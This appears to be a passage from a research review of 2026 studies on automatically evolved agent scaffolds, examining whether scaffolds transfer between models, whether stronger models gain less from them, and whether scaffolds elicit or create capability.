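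A plateau can also come from the tests that guide the search. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) combined the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search with Hyperagents' editable improver and ran the system with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. After a certain point in the run, the system found no better agent. Iacob explains in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it." The researchers then added a second agent to review the first one's code, and let the search improve the reviewer too. This version matched the original at equal cost and then kept improving.

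So the model had not reached its limit when the original search stalled. In both searches, the improver ran at high reasoning effort, but the agents that solved the tasks ran at low effort, which limits how much the model thinks before it answers. Iacob and colleagues then tested the two evolved agents at higher effort, alongside the same model in mini-SWE-agent, a simple existing scaffold. The table shows the share of held-out tasks solved.

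| Reasoning effort | Simple scaffold | Evolved, fixed tests | Evolved, improving reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The better evolved agent leads the simple scaffold by 13 points at low effort, 9 at medium and 3 at high. The other evolved agent's lead disappears at high effort. The evolved agents' scores are consecutive multiples of 1/28, so the held-out set may have only 28 tasks, which would make the smaller gaps weak evidence of a difference. Still, the unmodified agent could get most of the 13-point low-effort gain by thinking for longer, which suggests that the search mainly elicited ability that GPT-6 Astra already had.

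## Running an evolved scaffold on a different model

If a scaffold mainly corrects a model's mistakes, its value should depend on which model runs in it, because another model may make different mistakes. Earlier transfer tests showed large gains for one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's two agents and almost none for the other. Several studies from 2026 ran the same kind of test on newer models, with effects ranging from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 7.

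### Agentic Harness Engineering

The largest of these gains comes from AHE, the search method that Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. AHE stores a scaffold as files of seven kinds: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills, settings for sub-agents, and long-term memory. Middleware is code that steps in between the model's turns, for instance to stop it finishing too early. Skills are instruction files for particular kinds of work. The seed has only a prompt and a shell tool. Each round then goes as follows:

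1. The executor attempts every task at least twice in the current scaffold.
2. From the second round on, the system compares the results with the predictions attached to the previous edits, and undoes edits that did not work.
3. An agent called the Agent Debugger reads the records and reports why each task succeeded or failed.
4. The Evolve Agent edits the files. For each edit it notes the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.

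At the end, AHE returns the highest-scoring version of the scaffold. The Evolve Agent can't change the tests, the model or its reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort did all three jobs, so the gain did not depend on a stronger model proposing the changes.

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2's 89 tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's hand-built Codex scaffold scored 71.9%. About a third of the Evolve Agent's predicted fixes happened, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. It predicted only 11% of the tasks its edits broke, about twice the random rate. These side effects could also differ between models.

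Lin and colleagues then ran the finished scaffold, unchanged, on other models and compared each model's score with its score in the seed scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen-3.6-Plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. GPT-5.4 itself gained 2.3 points at both medium and extra-high reasoning effort. A 2.3-point gain is only about two tasks, but if the scaffold had no effect, all five results would be positive about 3% of the time (0.5^5).

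Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models rely on the coordination built into the scaffold, while a stronger model "re-derives the same coordination from its prompt at low marginal cost." This fits the small gains on GPT-5.4 but not the order of the other three models, since Gemini started lowest and gained the least of them. GPT-5.4 gained 7.3 points at high effort, the setting used in the search, which was more than it gained at medium effort. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to the scaffold's step budget and the time limit, which suited high effort. At extra-high effort, more runs exceeded the time limit and counted as failures.

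A more serious problem is that the transfer tests used the same 89 tasks as the search. Any advice in the scaffold that happens to solve particular tasks will help any model on them. The long-term memory holds 12 lessons about special cases, including one about cancelling work queued over a limit, which may matter for very few tasks. On 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which were not used in the search, GPT-5.4 scored 75.2% with the seed scaffold and 75.6% with the evolved one, a difference of two tasks. The evolved scaffold did use 12% fewer tokens on these tasks, which made the agent cheaper to run.

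The paper also concludes that tools and memory transfer across tasks and models while written strategy does not. Its evidence is a test that put one kind of component at a time into the seed scaffold. Memory alone scored 75.3%, tools 73.0%, middleware 71.9%, and the new system prompt 67.4%, which is below the seed scaffold's score. But that test used GPT-5.4 on the search tasks, so it can't show which components help a different model.

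### The transfer results side by side

Three other studies moved finished scaffolds between models and tested them on tasks outside the search. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) had agents edit their own code using only the records of earlier editing sessions, with no benchmark tasks. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) ran AHE separately on three models and swapped the resulting scaffolds. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) moved ten scaffolds from one commercial model, identified only as "the small model", to two open-weight models.

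In the table, the home model is the one the researchers evolved the scaffold for, and the receiving model is the one that later ran it. Gains are in percentage points over the seed running on the same model. SelfSearch produced two agents per search, so each of its rows has two figures.

| Study | Home model | Receiving model | Benchmark | Tasks | Gain at home | Gain after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
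| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 (high) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| | GPT-5.4 (high) | Qwen-3.6-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| | GPT-5.4 (high) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| | GPT-5.4 (high) | GPT-5.4 (medium; extra-high) | Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 7.3 | 2.3; 2.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 family | DeepSeek V4 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 120 | 2.5; 0 | 1.7; 3.3 |
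| | DeepSeek V4 family | GPT-5.6 Luna | SWE-bench Verified | 120 | 5.0; 5.0 | 4.2; 1.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2 and HLE | 55 | 5.5 | −7.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2 and HLE | 55 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 and HLE | 55 | 9.1 | −3.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Small model (ten scaffolds) | Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2 | SWE-rebench | 108 | about 3 on average | close to 0 on average |
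| | Small model (best case) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-rebench | 108 | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of expert-level academic questions, and SWE-rebench is a regularly updated collection of bug reports in the style of SWE-bench.

### SelfSearch: small gains in both directions

In SelfSearch, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro each edited an agent for ten generations, while GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same two families, solved the benchmark tasks. Luna and Flash were not used in the search, so the scaffolds could not adapt to their behavior. Even running a scaffold on a model from the same family as its editor is therefore a kind of transfer.

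With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the seed agent solved 98 of the 120 tasks (81.7%), and the two agents from the GPT search solved 100 (83.3%) and 102 (85.0%). With GPT-5.6 Luna, the seed agent solved 90 (75.0%), and the agents from the DeepSeek search solved 95 (79.2%) and 92 (76.7%). Each evolved agent therefore solved two to five more tasks than the seed agent running on the same model.

None of them exceeds chance by itself. If a scaffold has no effect, each task whose outcome changes is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A net gain of five tasks is the strongest evidence when it comes from five gains and no losses, but five changes would still all go in the same direction about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5^5). In practice, more outcomes change. If rerunning an agent changes 12 of the 120 outcomes (10%, a hypothetical rate slightly below the 13% that Liu and Han measured on hard tasks), the net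 score typically moves by about √12, or 3.5 tasks.

The four gains together are a little more convincing, but they aren't independent, because the two gains for each model are measured against the same run of the seed. If all the agents were equally good, the seed would come last of three about a third of the time for each model, and about one time in nine for both. So the results suggest a small benefit but don't establish it.

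A small benefit is plausible given what the changes were. The seed derives from the Darwin Gödel Machine's published code, and in its first three generations the GPT search added exact-text replacement and a way to view chosen lines of a file. The Darwin Gödel Machine had made the same two additions. They are useful to any model that edits code, although these newer models already solved at least three-quarters of the tasks without them.

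### SEAGym: gains and losses from the same method

SEAGym gives AHE a harder test than the original study, because it holds back 55 tasks from the search. AHE still improved all three models by 3.6 to 9.1 points when each ran in the scaffold evolved on it, but swapping scaffolds had uneven effects. GLM-5.1 gained 7.3 points in the scaffold evolved on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, twice as much as in its own, and lost 7.3 points in the one evolved on GPT-5.4.

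With one attempt at each of 55 tasks, a difference of 7.3 points is four tasks, 5.5 is three and 3.6 is two. By the same reasoning as before, even four changes would all go in the same direction by chance 12.5% of the time. Other runs from the study give a rough idea of the noise. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran in the seed scaffold on these tasks four times, at the start of four separate searches, and solved 21, 22, 23 and 23 of them. A difference of four tasks is larger than the two-task range across those runs, but four runs of one model are a small sample.

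Results also vary a lot between searches. When Zheng and colleagues changed only how many tasks AHE read before each update, from 20 to 10 or 80, the final scaffold lost 14.5 or 16.4 points on its home model, mainly because of faulty middleware. Since they swapped only one scaffold from each model, a second search on GPT-5.4 might have produced one that helped GLM-5.1.

Gains on the model a scaffold was evolved on did not always extend to different questions either. The scaffold evolved on GPT-5.4, in a search that used mathematics and physics, lowered that model's score by 7.5 points on 80 HLE questions from computer science and engineering. That is six fewer correct answers, a somewhat stronger result than the four-task changes.

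### VERSE: ten scaffolds and an average near zero

VERSE lets the proposer test a draft edit before submitting it. The ten scaffolds came from four existing search methods, the same four with VERSE's testing tools added, and two searches in which the proposer also rewrote its own tools. Wang and colleagues ran each scaffold three times on 108 held-out tasks, so these scores are less noisy than scores from a single attempt.

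On DeepSeek V3.2, the ten scaffolds averaged 26.5%, below the 28.1% the model scored with the seed scaffold, and only two beat the seed. On Qwen3-Coder-480B, most scored within about 2.5 points of the seed's 13.9%. However, there was little gain to transfer, since the average improvement on the small model across nine of the ten scaffolds was only 2.8 points.

In these experiments, the researchers reimplemented AHE, ran it on tasks from the first version of Terminal-Bench, and tested the resulting scaffold on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, which Lin and colleagues had used for both search and transfer. The small model gained 1.5 points, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.2, and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 3.4. This was not a replication, because the models were different and the search ran for three rounds instead of ten. Still, the original transfer gains were 5 to 10 points, and one would expect such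 a difference if part of those gains came from advice about the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks.

### Evo-Bench: repeating the search for each model

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reran the scaffold search each time it changed the executor model, so each model received a scaffold evolved for it. The paper describes evolved scaffolds as highly transferable, but this experiment doesn't test whether a scaffold evolved for one model works on another. The table shows scores on 448 held-out tasks involving web search, office work and general assistance.

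| Executor | Seed scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max as proposer | GLM-5.2 as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 48.4 |

All six searches produced gains, ranging from 4.7 to 15.3 points. This is good evidence that the search procedure works with different executors, but it doesn't show that a scaffold evolved on DeepSeek-V4-Flash would help GLM-5.2.

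Much of the gain comes from tools the seed scaffold lacked. The seed had only a shell and a command for submitting the answer. The proposers added tools for searching the web and reading pages, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on the search tasks rose from 11.7 to as much as 45.4, while its office score hardly changed. A search tool would probably transfer well, since any model without one has trouble finding an obscure page. Other changes can hurt even the model the scaffold was evolved for. With Qwen3.7-Max as the proposer, GLM-5.2's score on the general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9, although its overall score rose.

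### Shared errors and one model's habits

VERSE proposes that scaffolds transfer when they fix errors that many models make, but not when they fix one model's habits. The evidence comes from the scaffold that did best on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which raised that model's score from 13.9% to 21.0%.

In the seed scaffold, Qwen wrote every patch inside a shell command, using a "heredoc", a way of passing a block of text to the shell. If the text contains certain quotation marks or special characters, the shell can misread it and the edit fails. The evolved scaffold had an editing tool that bypasses the shell. Wang and colleagues compared the records of all 108 tasks and found eight that went from failure to success. In all eight, the seed run had failed because of a quoting error before the patch reached the file. With the new scaffold, Qwen used the editor on every task.

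By contrast, the scaffold from the full VERSE system mostly corrected the small model's own behaviour. It raised that model's score by 4.3 points, but lowered Qwen's by 1.2 and raised DeepSeek V3.2's by only 0.6.

The explanation needs some refinement, because the same editing tool that helped Qwen by 7.1 points came in a scaffold that helped DeepSeek V3.2 by only 0.9. An error can be common without affecting every model equally. What matters is how often the receiving model makes it, and what the repair costs when the model doesn't. As a rough formula,

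gain = f × r − (1 − f) × h

where f is the share of tasks on which the receiving model meets the problem, r is the share of those that the repair turns into successes, and h is the share of the remaining tasks that it spoils. Suppose a repair works 70% of the time and spoils 2% of the other tasks. If the model meets the problem on 10% of tasks, it gains about 5 points. If it meets the problem on only 2%, it loses about half a point. One unchanged scaffold can therefore help one model and slightly harm another.

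Terminal-Bench showed no similar jump, which fits this account. The executor in that setup never passes edits through shell quoting, so an editing tool has nothing to repair. SelfSearch's file editor is plausibly another shared repair, and its gains are small, as expected for models that already manage fairly well without it.

SEAGym's examples are harder to sort. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AHE added a rule to delete leftover files before submitting, after an extra compiled program caused a task to fail. Any model might leave such files behind. AHE also added middleware that requires web research and checking code before the agent answers an HLE question, because DeepSeek had been answering from memory. This may only use up time for a model that already checks its answers. A third repair fixed a fault in the scaffold rather than in any model: the search had introduced a badly formatted message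 that stopped most tasks from running.

Zheng and colleagues explain their mixed results similarly, arguing that gains transfer when the receiving model fails in the same ways as the home model. But they examined the edits after seeing which transfers had worked, and did not test the edits one at a time. In a stricter test, researchers would label in advance whether each edit fixes an error the models share or one specific to a single model, predict the edit's effect from how often the receiving model makes that error, and then test the edit separately.

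Another result from VERSE supports the idea that a scaffold adapts to its executor. In a separate experiment, VERSE evolved scaffolds on Python tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and tested them with the same executor on 107 newer tasks, most of them in Go, Java, Rust or TypeScript. The scaffolds from the full system beat the seed by 2.8 to 10.3 points, so these gains carried over to other programming languages better than the other set carried over to a different model.

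### Created or elicited

If a scaffold doesn't help other models, that is some evidence that it didn't create new capability, since a program that did the hard part of a task should help other capable models too. Most of the scaffolds in VERSE gave little or no benefit to either receiving model, which suggests that they contained few such programs.

Another possible explanation is that the receiving models had no room to improve, but this is unlikely for DeepSeek V3.2. A scaffold from HarnessX, one of the four existing methods, lowered its score from 28.1% to 24.7% when transferred unchanged. After one more round of search with DeepSeek V3.2 as the executor, the score rose to 33.3%. The model had room to improve, but the scaffold evolved for the small model did not suit it.

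Losses after transfer also suggest that a scaffold affects whether a model can use abilities it already has. If GLM-5.1's four-task loss in GPT-5.4's scaffold is real, then GLM-5.1 could solve those tasks in a plain scaffold and the evolved one prevented it from doing so.

The eight extra tasks Qwen completed with a transferred scaffold are a clear case of elicitation. Its earlier attempts had failed while it was entering a patch, and a more reliable way to enter text let it finish. The web tools in Evo-Bench come closer to creation in the weakest sense, because they give the agent access to information the model may never have learned, but the executor still has to use what it finds. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also had a scaffold evolved for it, but scored only 16.4 on the search tasks.

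AHE's transfer to weaker models is the most ambiguous case. GPT-5.4 wrote the lessons and tools, so the nine extra tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved on Terminal-Bench 2 may partly reflect GPT-5.4's knowledge. That knowledge would be new to DeepSeek-V4-Flash but would not extend what GPT-5.4 can do. Alternatively, DeepSeek-V4-Flash may already have been able to solve those tasks occasionally. Running it in the seed scaffold about 60 times on each of the nine tasks would help distinguish these explanations, but none of these transfer studies ran the seed more than a few times per task.

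## Whether stronger models gain less from better scaffolds

If scaffolds only elicit what a model can already do, a model that does well in a plain scaffold should gain less from a better one. AHE's transfer results weakly support this, since the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models all gained more from its scaffold than GPT-5.4 did at effort settings not used in the search. But results are hard to interpret when the same model writes the scaffold and runs in it. A strong model may need changes less but also write better ones, and its final score combines both effects.

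### Writing changes and benefiting from them

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, from May 2026, measures the two abilities separately. For an executor f and a proposer e, the gain is

Δ(f, e) = (score of f in the scaffold that e has updated) − (score of f in the seed scaffold)

A proposer's ability to write useful changes is its average Δ over three fixed executors. An executor's ability to benefit from changes is its highest Δ over three fixed proposers. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B serve as both the fixed executors and the fixed proposers.

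The agent works through its tasks in batches, and the proposer updates the scaffold after each batch, so the agent always attempts a task before that task can influence the scaffold. The proposer mostly writes skills (instruction files). On one of the three benchmarks it can also edit prompts and memories, but it can never change tools or control code.

The choice of proposer made little difference. On each benchmark, the best and worst of seven proposers were at most 3.1 points apart, and their ranking varied by benchmark. Qwen3-235B came first on SWE-bench Verified and last on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. On SkillsBench, a varied set of tasks that call for written procedures, the best proposer was the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, with an average gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6. In one SkillsBench task, Opus 4.6 as executor kept skipping a data-filtering step. Qwen3.5-9B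 and Opus 4.6 each wrote a skill with the same sequence of steps, and the agent succeeded with either one.

However, the averages may mask larger differences between proposers. On SWE-bench Verified, neither Claude executor gained more than 2.8 points from any of the three fixed proposers. If the Claude executors' gains hardly vary from one proposer to another, a 3-point gap in the average could reflect a 9-point gap on Qwen3-235B alone.

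The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) gave the opposite result, with GPT-4 improving its scaffold while GPT-3.5 and Mixtral mostly failed. This is probably because STOP required a working search program that could also rewrite its own code, whereas a skill is a page of instructions, and a capable executor can fill in what the page leaves out.

A later experiment supports this explanation. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, had four models rewrite the scaffold they ran in, starting from 49 lines of Python. They could change any part of it, and the system kept every version that ran, whatever its score. Over five rounds, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 5 points on held-out tasks from five benchmarks. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2.

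Luna gained 8.3 points in OpenAI's hand-built Codex, so it could benefit from a good scaffold. Its own scaffold failed mainly because the code deleted old parts of the conversation that Luna still needed, which made its runs longer. Luna mistook the longer runs for pointless repetition and cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. A weak proposer can therefore do well when it writes short instructions but badly when it writes unchecked control code.

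### Which models benefit

The executor made a much larger difference. The table gives each model's best gain in percentage points, with its starting score in the seed scaffold in brackets.

| Executor | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (from 3.6) | +1.0 (from 3.6) | +5.8 (from 0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (from 20.7) | +4.3 (from 25.0) | +1.1 (from 4.7) |
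| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (from 26.2) | +7.0 (from 28.0) | +7.0 (from 0.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (from 66.0) | +3.6 (from 42.4) | +15.1 (from 5.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (from 73.2) | +3.2 (from 54.0) | +3.5 (from 24.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (from 74.2) | +3.6 (from 61.0) | +5.8 (from 25.6) |

The researchers conclude that weak models benefit little, mid-range models most, and strong models less than mid-range ones. Only MCP-Atlas shows exactly this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, mid-range models gained the most, but the weakest model gained more than any Claude model. The SkillsBench scores are multiples of 1/86, so that set probably has 86 tasks. If so, the 5.8-point gains of Qwen3-32B and Opus 4.6 each amount to only five tasks.

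Taking the best of three proposers also inflates every gain. Liu and Han cite a study in which repeated runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified had standard deviations above 1.5 points. With that much noise, the best of three equally good runs will typically score about 1.3 points above their true average, which is half of what the Claude models gained.

### Why weak models leave a better scaffold unused

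A weak model has the most room to improve because it fails many tasks, but Qwen3-32B improved little. The researchers found that this was because it often didn't load the skills and often didn't follow the ones it did load.

A skill on SkillsBench helps only if the model loads it with a specific command. Opus 4.6 loaded at least one skill in 96% of its runs, GPT-OSS-120B in 45% and Qwen3-32B in 25%. In one failed run, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put the command inside a larger action. The software did not recognise the command there, so the skill's instructions never reached the model.

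Another model then judged whether the agent had followed the skills it loaded. By its judgment, Opus 4.6 did so in 76% of the runs where it loaded a skill, and Qwen3-32B in 14%. Multiplying these rates by how often each model loaded a skill shows that Opus 4.6 loaded and followed one in about 72% of all its runs, and Qwen3-32B in under 4%. In one case, Qwen3-32B ran the skill's first suggestion as if it were a finished script and gave up when it failed, although the skill listed alternatives. Its adherence, scored from 0 to 1, also fell during a run, from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end. Opus 4.6 went from 0.89 to 0.80.

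Loading a skill and following it are separate abilities. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus 4.6 but followed them in only 35% of those runs, and its SkillsBench score rose by only one task.

A scaffold can avoid both problems by acting without relying on the model. In *HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, many changes are small programs that run at fixed points and, for instance, edit the model's input or block a tool call. With Opus 4.6 proposing the changes, the small Qwen3.5-9B rose from 53.0% to 97.0% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 83.6% to 94.8%. But on WebShop, a shopping test, Qwen3.5-9B gained less than Sonnet, 13 points to 16. These are peak scores on the tasks that guided the search, with two attempts per task, so they overstate the gains for every model.

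### Meta-Harness

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold search method that relies on a strong proposer, Claude Code running on Opus 4.6. A folder stores the code, scores and full run records of every scaffold tried so far. The proposer searches this folder with ordinary commands, chooses which earlier version to build on, and writes new candidates. The system tests them and adds the results to the folder. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds.

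The full records seem to matter most. In a text classification experiment with GPT-OSS-120B as executor, the best scaffold reached 56.7% when the proposer could read the full records, 41.3% when the proposer saw only code and scores, and 38.7% when the proposer saw code, scores and written summaries of the runs. One run can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than the proposer can read at once, so it has to choose what to read.

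On Terminal-Bench 2, *Meta-Harness* produced a scaffold that beat Terminus-KIRA, a leading hand-built one, with Opus 4.6. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it ranked first among all reported agents and the improvement was larger than with Opus, which fits the idea that weaker models gain more. But a lead over rival agents also depends on how much work other developers had put into building agents for each model. How much of the lead comes from extra computation is a separate question.

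### Self-Harness and the strength of the seed

One result appears to contradict the idea that models with higher scores gain less. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each of three models improved its own scaffold without help from a stronger model. The system groups failed runs by cause, and the model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. The system keeps an edit only if it raises the score on the search tasks or on a second set of tasks, and lowers neither. The model never sees records from the second set, but those tasks help decide which edits are kept, so they are not fully held out. The table gives scores over both sets.

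| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiniMax M2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 (64 tasks) | 18.0 → 36.7 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.1 → 57.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | 19.5 → 41.5 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 52.0 → 55.5 |
| AppWorld (180 tasks) | 22.5 → 52.2 | 48.6 → 58.9 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

On the first two benchmarks, models with lower starting scores gained more. This was not true on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps such as a payment service. GLM-5 gained 40.6 points there, more than Qwen3.5, which started 22 points lower.

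GLM-5's gain came from two added rules: finish without a written answer when the task asks only for an action, and fetch every page of records before changing anything. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the seed agent read only the first page of a list of payments and then added an answer that the task did not call for. With the rules, the agent updated all 12 records and stopped correctly.

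The seed had a short prompt and standard tools for files and commands, but it evidently didn't tell the model how AppWorld requires tasks to end. GLM-5 could already do most of the work, and the rules let it get credit for that work. Qwen3.5's search found nearly the same two rules, and its score rose by 29.7 points, to 52.2%. After these similar repairs, GLM-5 led Qwen3.5 by 33 points, up from 22. A fault that blocks every model makes their scores more alike, and repairing it can help the strongest model most.

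Xu found a still larger gain with a frontier model. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching a large collection of documents, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34% in the 49-line seed scaffold and 90% in the evolved one. The seed passed the full output of every command to the model, and 65 tasks ended abruptly because the text was too long. The evolved scaffold truncated long outputs, and Sol then solved 57 of those 65 tasks. On four other benchmarks that were not used to evolve the scaffold, Sol gained an average of only 1.6 points. A strong model can thus gain a lot from a better scaffold if the old one was seriously flawed.

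### Human-built scaffolds

Starting from a better scaffold gives a more realistic estimate of the remaining gains. Two studies from autumn 2026 show how much the scaffold matters as models improve, but they compare human-written scaffolds, so they provide no direct evidence about self-modification.

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected scores from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands scored 13.60 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with little more than a command line. The gap shrank to 5.47 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.60 to 4.07 points between the same two models. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent, close to the 66.4% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in OpenHands.

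The researchers then ran their own test of ten models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, using both mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. In the Qwen family, OpenCode's lead narrowed from about 6 points with the weakest model to 2.7 with the strongest. In the DeepSeek family, OpenCode hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, helped the models in the middle more, and led by only 0.6 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (34.3% to 33.7%). The DeepSeek results resemble the pattern for evolved skills, where some models are too weak to use the help and others no longer need it.

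The trend reversed on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, where an agent must write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, only the strongest models consistently did better in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.3 points.

Hu and colleagues also built their own scaffold by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent. When rebuilding the program jq, the minimal agent ran 133 experiments on the original and passed 25% of the tests. In the fuller scaffold, the same model ran 43 experiments and passed 68% of the tests. The model could already write much more of the program, but it had spent its effort badly in the minimal scaffold.

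Liu and Han compared three scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and found that none was consistently best. On 391 of the easier tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% with all three. On the 45 hardest tasks, it solved 36 to 38 in every run. The gaps between scaffolds were wider for the weaker Qwen models, at 5 and 9 points on the easier tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was an exception to this trend, because it was in the upper half of the group of models but OpenCode still had a 14-point lead with it.

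Costs often differed more between scaffolds than scores did. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest tasks, the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because the model took more steps there. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

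### Three causes of shrinking gains

A stronger model can gain less from a better scaffold because of the benchmark, the model's training, or a real limit on what the model can do. Only the last is evidence that scaffolds cannot take a model beyond its existing competence.

**The benchmark's ceiling.** A model that starts at 90% can't gain more than 10 points. One way to allow for this is to divide the gain by the share of tasks the model was failing:

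share of failures removed = gain / (100 − starting score)

| Comparison | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved scaffold, ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B: 94% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 68% |
| Evolved skills, MCP-Atlas | GPT-OSS-120B: 10% | Claude Opus 4.6: 9% |
| Evolved skills, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-235B: 24% | Claude Opus 4.6: 10% |
| OpenHands over mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 29% | Claude 4 Sonnet: 16% |

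On MCP-Atlas, the adjustment removes nearly all of the difference between the two models. On ALFWorld, the ceiling explains most of the difference, since both models finished within a few points of 100%. The ceiling explains much less on SWE-bench Verified, where the stronger models also removed a smaller share of their failures. This holds even if a tenth of the tasks are broken and the real ceiling is 90%. A ceiling also cannot explain why OpenCode's lead almost disappeared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SWE-bench Pro, because the model was still failing two-thirds of the tasks.

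Developers may train newer models to plan, check their work and edit files carefully, which leaves less for a scaffold to add. *Beyond the Model* suggests this explanation for bug fixing, which has had years of attention, and it would explain why OpenCode still helps on ProgramBench. Liu and Han found that removing Claude Code's file-editing tools changed Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hardest tasks by no more than one task. By contrast, a better editing tool accounted for much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

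*HarnessX* tests such training directly. A model was trained on records from successive versions of its scaffold, which added 4.7 points to what scaffold changes alone had achieved. Running the trained model in the original scaffold would show whether it now needs the later versions less. Training can also make a model depend more on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

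If training explains the shrinking gains, the older scaffolds were eliciting abilities that newer models show without help. Scaffolds may still improve results on tasks that developers haven't yet trained models for.

The best evidence that a model's competence limits what a scaffold can add comes from tasks that a larger model can solve and a smaller one can't, whatever its scaffold. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used Meta-Harness to evolve scaffolds for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one document. On easy and medium questions, some of the 40 candidate scaffolds let Qwen3-8B match or beat Qwen3-32B in the plain scaffold. On hard questions none did, however many attempts the models had. Qwen3-8B still had room to improve on these, since Qwen3-32B answered more of them.

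The same study reports a similar shortfall on hard AppWorld tasks, but there it used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, on both sides of the comparison. No evolved scaffold at medium reasoning effort did better than the plain scaffold at high effort. A limit of the model can't explain this, because the model did at least as well at high effort without an evolved scaffold. As in the Red Queen Gödel Machine's experiments with GPT-6 Astra, the search didn't find a scaffold that brought out all the model could do.

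## Scaffold search against repeated attempts on an equal budget

Higher reasoning effort and repeated attempts can both get more out of a model without changing its scaffold. A five-round scaffold search gives the agent five runs at each task in the search set, with feedback after each run, so some failures will turn into successes even if none of the edits helps. Comparing the search with repeated attempts on an equal budget shows what the edits add.

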